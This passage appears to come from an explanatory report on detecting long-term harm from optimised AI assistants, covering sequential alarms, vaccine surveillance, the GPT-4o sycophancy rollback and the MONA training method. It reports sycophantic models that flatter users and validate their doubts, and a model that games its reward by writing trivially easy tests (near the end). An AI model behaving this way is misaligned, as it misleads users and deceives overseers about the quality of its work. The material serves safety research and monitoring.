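The figures are a lower bound on regret, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and missed anyone who regretted a message a week later but never mentioned it to Claude. The ratings also don't show that distortion caused the approval, because people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

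Training on a reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the pattern in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among 32 model-written replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were harmful. The preference model, which was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, encouraged the behaviour less than the raw ratings might suggest, but didn't correct it.

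### What each design can establish

Random assignment can show only what caused the difference between the groups. To show that an effect is delayed, researchers also have to measure that difference both early and late in the trial. A three-week trial doesn't show a delay if the effect was already there in the first week.

| Study | Causation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, for warm versions against cold ones | Yes, the effect on appeal changed over 20 chats |
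| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, for sycophantic against neutral | Not clearly, because the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, for the style of advice | No, one conversation |
| Fang and colleagues, assigned conditions | The design could show it, but found no effect | No |
| Fang and colleagues, amount of use | No | No |
| Therabot | Yes, for access against waiting | No, but the benefit was still there after eight weeks |
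| Polish colonoscopies | No | No, only a change within three months |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No, apart from regret within a conversation |

The longest of these randomised trials lasted eight weeks, so none can replace the makers' own three-month calls.

### Monitoring histories and warning signs

Several proposals from 2026 would make longer observation routine. Li and colleagues want developers to test whole histories of use, varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. A test might check whether the assistant's statements about an unresolved quarrel become more certain each time the user brings it up. Simulated users are enough to show how the assistant behaves, but Li and colleagues stress that only studies of people can show that anyone becomes dependent or distressed.

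*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) uses clinical supervision as a model for monitoring AI systems. Even good therapists regularly discuss their work with a supervisor, who watches for gradual problems. The equivalent for AI systems would track how conversations change across sessions, look for growing dependence or reinforced false beliefs in users, and include a set procedure for acting on them.

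Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users who opt in about regret and progress days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers first to evaluate models and, once validated, to train them. Developers who train on the answers would need different questions for their audit measure. Users who still hold a false belief won't report regretting it, so developers should also ask about facts, such as whether the user paid a penalty or is still in touch with a friend.

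Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose a cheaper approach than measuring psychological harm, which depends on the user and may build up slowly. They look for eight behaviours in the AI's replies. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. The others are encouraging attachment, presenting the AI as a replacement for people, promising unconditional agreement and helping to violate someone's privacy. A simple classifier screens every reply, and a language model judges only the suspicious ones. On replies labelled by a human, an average of 86% of the system's flags were correct across the eight behaviours, and it found an average of 76% of the cases. In a public collection of real chats, the screening cut calls to the language model by 97%.

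Those accuracy figures come from a sample chosen to include many examples, and precision (the share of flags that are correct) falls when a behaviour is rare. If a detector finds 76% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other replies, its precision is 97% when 30% of replies show the behaviour, but only 7% when one in 1,000 does.

A larger gap is that nobody has shown these flags predict harm. The list covers some of the behaviour that Kirk and colleagues tested, but it would miss much of what Ibrahim and colleagues tested, because an AI can affirm a user's every choice without promising to do so. The makers could test the flags by using their three-month calls to compare how users with many flagged replies and users with few are faring. Even a strong association would only be a reason to investigate, since vulnerable users may prompt more of these replies.

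### Cost, delay and privacy

Critics object that long studies are expensive, slow and intrusive. The developer may have replaced the model by the time a trial finishes. Follow-up answers are sparse and self-selected. Monitoring users' whole histories requires storing some of the most private things they write.

The cost of a study depends mostly on the size of the effect it needs to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour plus a $10 bonus. If each of 12 sessions takes 15 minutes, that comes to $46 per person. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes two groups of 400 people, which would cost about $37,000 before fees and staff. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations equally reliably would cost about $590,000. A large developer can afford either study, but not for every small change to every model.

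Li and colleagues reply that developers should match the evidence to what they claim for a product and how it could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task needs less study than a permanent personal adviser, and developers can try easily reversible safeguards while they gather stronger evidence. Anderson and colleagues add that the alternative is to keep optimising engagement and retention, which also shapes people's lives, without anyone auditing the long-term effects.

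This answers the objection about cost well, provided developers consider both how they advertise a product and how people use it. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third of people had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. A developer may advertise an assistant for help with taxes and leases, but if many users ask it about their marriages, the product needs the evidence expected of a personal adviser.

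Privacy is harder to resolve. Li and colleagues warn that a safety system can create a new risk by collecting more personal information. They ask for consent, limited retention and minimal data collection. Scanning only the AI's replies helps somewhat, but replies often repeat what the user said. Asking a small random sample of users for permission to follow their conversations would expose far fewer people than monitoring everyone, but it would miss those who refuse, who may include the users with the most to hide or lose.

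## Setting an alarm on accumulating evidence

Trials compare versions at a few planned times, but people use the assistant every day. Its makers therefore also need a monitor, a rule for checking outcomes as they arrive and raising an alarm when harm has probably increased. The outcomes come from the audit measure, the three-month calls. Suppose the makers complete 200 calls a day, each about one conversation, and that until now 1% of these conversations have harmed the user, for example through a penalty or a missed deadline. The makers want to find out quickly if the rate rises to 1.5%.

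### Why ordinary tests don't work

An ordinary significance test assumes that somebody analyses the data once. If nothing had changed and the makers tested all their data so far every week at the 5% level, they would have almost a one in three chance of a false alarm within a year. Each test gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold, and if they never stopped testing, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

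Testing each day's calls separately is no better. A day's 200 calls include an average of two harmful conversations before the rise and three after it. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm only when there are at least six, which happens on 1.6% of days before the rise and 8% of days after. The makers would get about six false alarms a year and would miss the real rise on most days. Over 30 days, however, the expected total goes from 60 to 90, a difference of almost four standard errors. The daily test misses this difference because it doesn't combine results across days.

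### The CUSUM algorithm

The statistician E. S. Page published a way to add up weak evidence in 1954. It is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the standard version. The makers first write down the probability of each outcome at the baseline rate (f₀) and at the raised rate they want to detect (f₁). Then they proceed as follows:

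1. Start with a total W of zero.
2. After each call, calculate z = ln(f₁/f₀) for the outcome. A harmful conversation gives ln(0.015/0.01), or +0.405. A harmless one gives ln(0.985/0.99), or −0.005.
3. Add z to W. If the result is negative, set W to zero.
4. If W is above a threshold b, raise the alarm. Otherwise wait for the next call.

In symbols,

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t)$$

About 80 harmless conversations cancel one harmful one, so W tends to fall at a harm rate of 1% and to rise at 1.5%. The reset to zero prevents a long period at the baseline rate from delaying the alarm when harm later increases. Without it, W would be at about −9.6 after 10,000 conversations at the baseline rate, and if the rate then rose to 1.5%, W would take almost 9,000 more conversations to get back to zero.

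### Trading false alarms against delay

A monitor's average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. Its detection delay is the expected number of observations between a change and the alarm. If the makers have correctly specified the rates before and after the change, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

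After the rise, W grows on average by the KL divergence between the new and old outcome distributions:

$$D = 0.015\ln\frac{0.015}{0.01} + 0.985\ln\frac{0.985}{0.99} \approx 0.0011 \text{ nats per conversation}$$

The delay is therefore roughly b/D. Setting the threshold b to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. If γ is a million conversations, the threshold is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 and the delay is about 12,600 conversations, or 63 days at 200 conversations a day.

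This guarantee is very conservative. With a threshold of 13.8, the average time to a false alarm is actually more than a billion conversations. A threshold of about 6.7 reduces it to a million and cuts the detection delay to about 5,400 conversations, or 27 days. The makers can find such a threshold by running the monitor on simulated data with a harm rate of 1%. But relying on the lower threshold requires knowing the baseline precisely. If the true baseline is 1.1%, the average time to a false alarm drops from a million conversations to about 130,000, which is less than two years of calls. Each unit added to the threshold for extra caution multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and delays detection by only about 900 conversations.

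### Ninety days before any evidence

The calls come 90 days after a conversation, so a version released today produces no evidence for 90 days. With the cautious threshold, the alarm sounds on average 153 days after the change. By then, the makers have released about five more versions.

If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, the rise harms 50 extra users daily, or 4,500 during the lag and another 3,150 while the evidence builds up. Making ten times as many calls would shorten the second period from 63 days to 6, but the total number of extra users harmed would fall only from about 7,650 to 4,800. A surrogate that shortened the lag to a week would help more, if the makers could trust it. They could also release each new version to a tenth of users at first and take all 200 daily calls from that group. The alarm would take just as long, but the number of extra users harmed would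 fall to about 765.

### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

The tuned threshold of 6.7 assumes that conversations are independent and the baseline rate stays the same. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) provides alarms that need neither assumption.

Their building block is the e-process, which we can think of as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that harm has risen, at odds that are fair or worse if it hasn't. In that case, the gambler's expected wealth is at most $1 whenever they stop, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the makers set the alarm at $20, they can check after every call and stop whenever they like, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the example, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a harmful conversation and by 0.985/0.99 after a harmless one. These odds are fair or worse for the gambler as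 long as every conversation's chance of harm, given everything before it, is at most 1%. The chance may vary below that limit, and conversations may influence one another.

An e-process tests whether harm was above the baseline from the start. To detect a change at an unknown time, an e-detector opens a new $1 bet with every observation and adds up the wealth from all the bets. While harm stays at the baseline, the expected total can't exceed the money put in, which is $1 per observation. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $1 million, the gambler must on average have put in at least $1 million by then, so a false alarm takes at least a million observations on average. Shin and colleagues tried the method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results are hard to fit to any standard distribution. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season,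 after LeBron James returned.

The wait for an alarm is sometimes longer than with a single test planned in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% that was there from the start, the single test would need about 2,800 calls and the e-process roughly 4,100, although half the time the e-process would raise the alarm within about 2,100. Without a well-known, stable baseline, the makers also can't safely lower the e-detector's threshold to shorten the delay. Limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm lengthens the delay further, because later bets must then start with ever smaller stakes. Shin and colleagues explain that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a product that will run for years, it makes more sense to limit how often false alarms happen.

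### How vaccine surveillance found a real harm

The Vaccine Safety Datalink has run alarms of this kind since 2005. It links the vaccination and medical records of millions of members of American health organisations, and analysts update the data weekly. One reason for building it, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), was that more than 500,000 infants had received a rotavirus vaccine by the time its maker withdrew it in 1999 over cases of bowel obstruction.

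The first version of the system had to specify the size of the increase in advance, as CUSUM does. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase could raise the alarm while a test for a doubling favoured no increase at all. The statistician Martin Kulldorff therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which estimates the increase from the data. With c events observed and μ expected, its statistic is

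$$\mathrm{LLR} = (\mu - c) + c\,\ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

whenever c is above μ, and zero otherwise. The critical value depends on how long surveillance will last. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculate that it is 3.63 if analysts stop at 20 expected events and 4.32 if they stop at 1,000, for a 5% chance of any false alarm. With the first value, it takes 13 events to raise the alarm when 5 are expected, whereas a single planned test would need only 10.

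A monitor can work better if it requires a minimum number of events before raising an alarm. If the risk has doubled and surveillance stops at 20 expected events, a minimum of six raises the chance of detection from 92% to 95% and slightly shortens the average time to an alarm. Because the monitor can't raise an alarm after only one or two early events, it can use a lower critical value later. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six.

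In 2007 the Datalink began to monitor six outcomes of a vaccine that combined protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in one injection. After about 43,000 doses, MaxSPRT signalled too many seizures. The study *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports how the investigators checked the alarm:

- They reviewed 451 medical charts and found that 94% of the recorded seizures were real and 87% were caused by fever.
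- They looked at timing. Seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, as with earlier measles vaccines, but the peak was about twice as high.
- They replaced the historical baseline with recent years only, and then compared this period with later weeks in the same children. The increase remained both times.

With data from about twice as many doses, the relative risk of seizure was 1.98 (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73) compared with separate injections on the same day, or one extra seizure per 2,300 doses. A separate study by the manufacturer found a similar increase, according to *Policy Recommendations for Use of Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) Vaccine* from the CDC, the American public health agency. The government's vaccine advisers dropped their preference for the combined injection in February 2008. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose in young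 children unless parents preferred the combined one. These seizures usually pass without lasting harm, so the advisers didn't withdraw the vaccine.

### Nine false alarms out of ten

That signal was the exception. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Ten signals appeared, and nine were spurious. If each of these 25 to 35 comparisons had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect only one or two false alarms by chance. Most of the spurious signals had causes that changing the threshold would not correct, such as inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

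A later alarm shows how a comparison group can mislead. In late 2022 the Datalink signalled an excess of strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster, compared with the following three weeks. By early January 2023, there had been 130 strokes in the first period and 92 in the second, for an adjusted ratio of 1.47. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) also compared both periods with people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't had it, and found ratios of 1.07 for the first three weeks and 0.76 for the next three. The alarm therefore seems to have come largely from unusually few strokes in the comparison period. *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, 2023) reports that by April the original ratio had fallen to 1.26 and had not met the alarm criterion for ten weeks.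 Other American and international systems had found no increase.

Sequential tests can also miss real harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of past records from about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected four of five known drug risks and raised no alarm for two negative-control drugs.

### Slow drift, many metrics and small groups

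Optimisation often causes a slow drift instead of a jump. The total in a CUSUM built to detect a rise to 1.5% grows on average only while the harm rate is above about 1.23%. If the rate rises from 1% by 0.05 percentage points a month, the total will mostly stay near zero for almost five months. The makers can run several monitors side by side, each tuned to a different rise, and add ln K to the threshold to allow for K monitors. Using ten monitors raises the threshold by 2.3 nats, which adds about 2,100 conversations to the detection time at a harm rate of 1.5%. Small rises still take a very long time to detect. With the cautious threshold, even a monitor tuned to a rise from 1% to 1.1% needs about 280,000 conversations, or almost four years of calls.

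If the makers re-estimate the baseline every month from recent calls, or compare each version only with the last, they will miss a slow increase. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points to work on groups of AI agents for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate, because the agents learn or their inputs change. The makers can keep the original baseline for the alarm and run a second monitor with an updated baseline, which helps them distinguish a new jump from an old drift.

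The same correction works for many metrics. With 100 of them, each threshold goes up by 4.6, which adds about three weeks to detecting a rise to 1.5%. Monitoring subgroups can be worth this delay. If harm triples from 1% to 3% among the 5% of users who ask about immigration, the overall rate rises only to 1.1%, which would take almost four years to detect. A monitor for this group gets only ten calls a day, but it would raise the alarm after about 140 days, even with the higher threshold.

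Vaccine surveillance has found both useful and doubtful subgroups. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination* reports that in 2010–11 the increase in seizures after a flu vaccine was much larger in children who received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same time, with a rate ratio of 5.9. In the stroke investigation, people who also had a high-dose or boosted flu vaccine on the same day had a ratio of 2.00, based on 40 strokes against 20. With longer follow-up the ratio fell to 1.59, and the investigators could not determine whether the combination mattered. A subgroup chosen after an alarm needs confirmation on new data.

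### Late reports and changing users

Some harms take longer to surface than others, so the latest figures look better than they should. Imagine that the makers also track fines, and that 40% of them come to light within 30 days of a conversation, 70% within 60 and all within 90. The true rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. Three monthly groups of 1,000 conversations then look like this:

| Age of the group | Fines expected at 1%, once complete | Fines expected at 1%, by now | Fines reported by now |
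|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 60 days | 10 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 30 days | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 31.5 |

A count of 31.5 fines looks normal against the 30 expected in total, but it is 50% higher than the 21 that should have appeared by now. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 vaccine surveillance systems and found that some adjusted for reporting delays in this way, while others waited until the data were complete. Waiting is simpler but delays detection. The adjustment relies on the old pattern of reporting delays, so it would miss harm from a version that made users slower to notice their mistakes.

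Records also change after analysts have tested them, for instance when someone corrects a diagnosis. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that sequential tests usually assume this doesn't happen. The makers should save the data behind every analysis and enter an outcome in the monitor only once it is settled. They can still update the monitor daily, and Silva and Kulldorff advise testing as soon as new data arrive.

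A change in the mix of users can shift the harm rate even if the assistant stays the same. CUSUM can handle this if f₀ and f₁ use the baseline for each type of conversation, such as 0.5% for tax questions and 2% for legal disputes, but CUSUM can't adjust for changes that nobody recorded. When the Datalink's developers first compared an older whooping cough vaccine with its replacement, the older one appeared to cause fewer seizures, contrary to earlier trials. This was probably because the health organisations had become better at recording seizures over time, and Davis reports that the result reversed once the developers corrected for this. A randomised holdout avoids the problem because better recording affects both groups.

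### Interventions that hide the harm they prevent

Once the makers suspect a problem, they will probably try to protect users. Staff might phone people who received risky tax advice and correct it before the deadline. If a new version would harm 1.5% of users and the staff prevent a third of that, the monitor records 1% and raises no alarm. The version is still worse, and the prevented harm will return when the staff are busy or the makers end the scheme to save money.

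The makers therefore need to monitor how often staff step in as well as how often users come to harm. If staff correct 50 conversations in every 1,000, and one in ten of those would have ended badly, they prevent five harms per 1,000. Adding these to the ten that still occur gives an underlying rate of 1.5%. The one-in-ten figure is the weak point because it has to be estimated. Where the possible harm is minor and users have agreed, the makers can withhold corrections from a random few and see how many come to harm. They can't do this for serious harms, so they should ask independent experts to judge the uncorrected advice.

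If users hear about a problem and start checking the assistant's answers, harm also falls even though the advice hasn't improved. Neither kind of protection affects experts' grades on a fixed set of test questions that the makers put to every version.

### Newer monitors for AI systems

Recent work adapts these methods to AI models whose true results are scarce or late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with automatic predictions for the rest. For the assistant, a classifier could estimate the risk of harm in every conversation, and the follow-up calls would be used to correct its errors. If the classifier predicts a harm rate of 3.0% among the conversations the makers followed up, but only 1.2% of those were harmful, it overestimates by 1.8 points. If it predicts 3.4% across all conversations,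 subtracting those 1.8 points gives a corrected estimate of 1.6%. The calls alone would have given 1.2%, because they happened to include too few risky conversations. But the correction is 90 days old, and may be wrong for a version that has learned to write harmful replies the classifier doesn't recognise.

Many monitors react to any change in a model's inputs or outputs, even if it is harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) favours methods that respond only to changes that worsen performance, since a harmless shift shouldn't trigger a costly intervention.

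*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested an alarm on a small open language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with an allowed miss rate of 10%. Within 5,000 questions, the alarm went off in every simulated run with a harmful change and in none of the runs without one. Detection was weaker when the miss rate was only just above the limit. The researchers also replaced the model with a smaller one. The new model's miss rate averaged 9.9% when they calibrated it on fresh data, but rose to as much as 16.4% when they reused the old model's scores. The assistant's makers face the same problem whenever they change the classifier or the model behind it. However, the experiment was an easier case than theirs because the right answers were available immediately.

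### What to fix before launch

Once the data start to arrive, it is tempting to adjust the rules to fit them. Before the release, the makers should write down:

1. What counts as harm, who judges it without knowing the version, and how long after a conversation it can still count.
2. The baseline rate for each important type of conversation, measured by the same calls and questions that the monitor will use.
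3. The smallest rise worth detecting, the acceptable time between false alarms, and the threshold that follows from them.
4. The full list of metrics and subgroups, with the correction for their number.
5. How to treat late reports, corrected records, users who don't answer and harms that staff prevented.
6. The expected number of extra people harmed before an alarm, including those harmed during the lag. If this number is unacceptable, fewer users should get the version at first.
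7. Who investigates an alarm, and in what order. Checks for data errors and changes in recording come first because they are quick and explain many false alarms. Other comparison groups, the timing of the harms and a review of individual cases follow.

They should then do a trial run on last year's calls. They can run the monitor on the records as they are to see how often it raises a false alarm, then add invented harms to see how long it takes to detect them. It also helps to track an outcome that the assistant can't plausibly affect, such as how often users have moved house. If that outcome triggers an alarm, the fault probably lies in the data or the comparison.

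## Deciding whether to continue, weaken or reverse the optimisation

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The measurements looked good, although some expert testers were uneasy. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

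### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on April 29, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

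For example, suppose the main reward takes 3 points off a flattering reply, and each of three changes raises that reply's total score by 1.2 points. With only one of the changes, flattery still has a net loss of 1.8 points, but with all three it has a net gain of 0.6 points.

OpenAI reviewed the combined model in several ways before the launch:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
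- Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't designed to find a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B test couldn't have caught the problem. It measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. Adding more users would only have given a more precise measure of how much people liked the model. A test for sycophancy, run on the combined model and its predecessor, probably would have caught the problem, since the change was obvious within days of release. OpenAI could also have stopped the launch if it had treated the testers' unease as a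 reason to investigate. A survey of users three months later would have helped only if a trial group had received the update three months before everyone else.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and this greatly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a staggered release would have exposed far fewer people to the update.

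OpenAI first promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. In a later post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an opt-in trial phase. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, as documented in the model's system card.

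### Sycophancy in current models

Whether such changes appear to have worked depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used short probes, such as checking whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user objects, and found no sycophantic replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompt. The paper presents this as a sign that the probes have become too easy.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in longer conversations, in which a simulated user pressed each model over five messages and adapted to its replies. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed nearly all of them. The rates overstate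 how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because the researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

Sycophancy also doesn't always distort what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, apparently because they also picked up useful information. A version told to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but didn't drive them apart. People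 found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The tests covered single decisions, mostly of the kind economists study, so they can't rule out the slower effects that appeared in the three-week trial of personal advice. The results do suggest that developers should measure effects on users as well as how agreeable the replies are.

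### Choosing a response

Once a team has evidence that optimisation is harming users, it can respond in at least five ways:

| Response | When it helps | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | The target rose before it fell, and an audit shows roughly where | Any gains beyond that point | The model trained on legal questions was already losing accuracy a tenth of the way through |
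| Lower the proxy's weight | The proxy is informative, and other rewards counter its errors | Slower progress on problems that the proxy does detect | Meta's chatbot lost a little helpfulness even at the lower weight on hearts |
| Constrain neglected qualities | Somebody can measure them | More tests, and possible damage to other qualities | Models told to be accurate became colder |
| Restart from an earlier version | A sound version exists, and the reward has changed since | More training and the loss of real progress | In the four-round experiment, going only part of the way back didn't rescue the worst runs |
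| Withdraw | Users are still being harmed, and the old version is safer | Everyone loses the improvements | Harm from earlier use remains, and the old version may have a milder form of the fault |

Stopping early and penalising divergence both keep a model near its starting point. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that distance from that point has no direct connection to how dangerous the behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. The right limit is also hard to choose if nobody can see the bad behaviour when it occurs.

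Lowering a proxy's weight in training achieves little if the same proxy still decides which version to release. OpenAI could have removed the thumbs-up reward and still launched a flattering model because users in A/B tests liked it. Removing a reward altogether can be right, as the multitask model showed. But OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could use low ratings to find faults without rewarding high ones.

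Constraints have the best-documented side effects. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a system prompt that told models to put accuracy first, and it cut sycophancy in all eight models by 24 to 57 percentage points. They also ran 110 scenarios testing whether the models acknowledged users' feelings accurately and respected their choices, and failures rose in every model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, but these failures rose from 5.5% to 42%, which a developer who tested only for sycophancy would have missed.

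When a third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, Gemini failed 25% of the sycophancy scenarios and about 1% of the others. The researchers had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also warn against training on their judge's scores, because a model would learn to satisfy that judge's interpretation of ten rules, and the constraint would become another proxy.

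The usual approach in AI development is to patch: developers notice a fault and change the reward so that it no longer reinforces it. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this requires people to recognise the bad behaviour, fix it without breaking something else, and replace the running system, all before serious damage occurs. OpenAI met these conditions within days because flattery is easy to recognise. If a fault shows up only in the three-month calls, the delay in detecting it is enough to violate the last condition.

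When the cause is unclear, withdrawal is usually the best first step because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. The team can then return to the last sound version and test the suspected changes one at a time and in combination. Continuing to train the faulty model is a poor alternative because badly overoptimised models in the four-round experiment never recovered that way.

### Keeping the reward uncertain

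People can game a measure more easily if they know exactly what it rewards. When *U.S. News* published its formula for ranking law schools, some schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figures. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when it helps to keep people uncertain about which measure will count.

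In their model, an agent does two tasks and the principal wants a balance of both. One task takes the agent λ times as much effort per unit as the other, but only the agent knows which. If the principal openly pays the same for both, the agent does only the easier one. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would remove this bias, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because at least one type of agent would choose the contract meant for the other type and do only the task it finds easier.

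The principal can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns β per unit and which earns only kβ, where k is below 1. An agent who has worked on one task alone might then be paid well or badly, depending on the coin. Someone who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. As long as the agent does some of each, the difference in effort is

$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

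where r is the agent's aversion to risk. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more, β is 1 and the losing task earns nothing (k = 0). With r = 4, the agent puts 0.23 units into the easy task and 0.19 into the hard one. With r = 1, the split is 0.31 to 0.12. Once r falls below about 0.4, the agent gambles and does only the easy task.

The agent has to be paid more to accept this risk, so uncertainty isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if any of these conditions fails:

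- The agent knows something about the tasks that the principal doesn't.
- The agent dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The principal's need for balance outweighs the agent's difference in cost between the tasks.

Uncertainty is most likely to benefit the principal when the agent only slightly prefers one task and is very risk-averse, and when measurement errors are small or strongly correlated between tasks. The principal must also be able to measure both tasks. When there are many tasks, the principal can save money by measuring and rewarding only a few chosen at random.

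The assistant's makers could use this to set a product team's bonus. At the end of each quarter, a random draw would decide whether the bonus depends mostly on experts' grades for correct facts or on their grades for warnings about hidden traps. The draw would do little in training the assistant itself, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, regardless of how much the reward varies. Rewarding each measure half the time gives the same average as always rewarding half of each, but adds noise. The assistant might still improve because its makers had begun to reward warnings, but keeping the choice of measure secret would not help.

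### Rewarding one step at a time

An AI agent can also exploit a reward through a series of actions that look harmless separately. Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method for this problem called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point, even when nobody understands why. MONA strengthens an action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be later:

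$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here i is the current step, r is the reward at each step, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and the superscripts I and A mark the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The overseer must judge the action before seeing how it turns out.

Suppose the assistant is trained on pairs of chats with the same user. A complete answer gets a reward of 0.8 in the first chat and 0.8 in the second. Leaving out a step gets 0.7 in the first chat, then 1.0 when the user comes back in trouble and the assistant solves the problem. Ordinary training favours leaving out the step because the total reward is 1.7 rather than 1.6. MONA compares only the first-chat rewards, 0.8 and 0.7, so it favours the complete answer. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead under MONA when the overseer recognises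 an action's future value. If asking to see the lease first gets only 0.6 but the overseer adds 0.3 for its future value, MONA favours asking because the total of 0.9 is higher than the complete answer's 0.8.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

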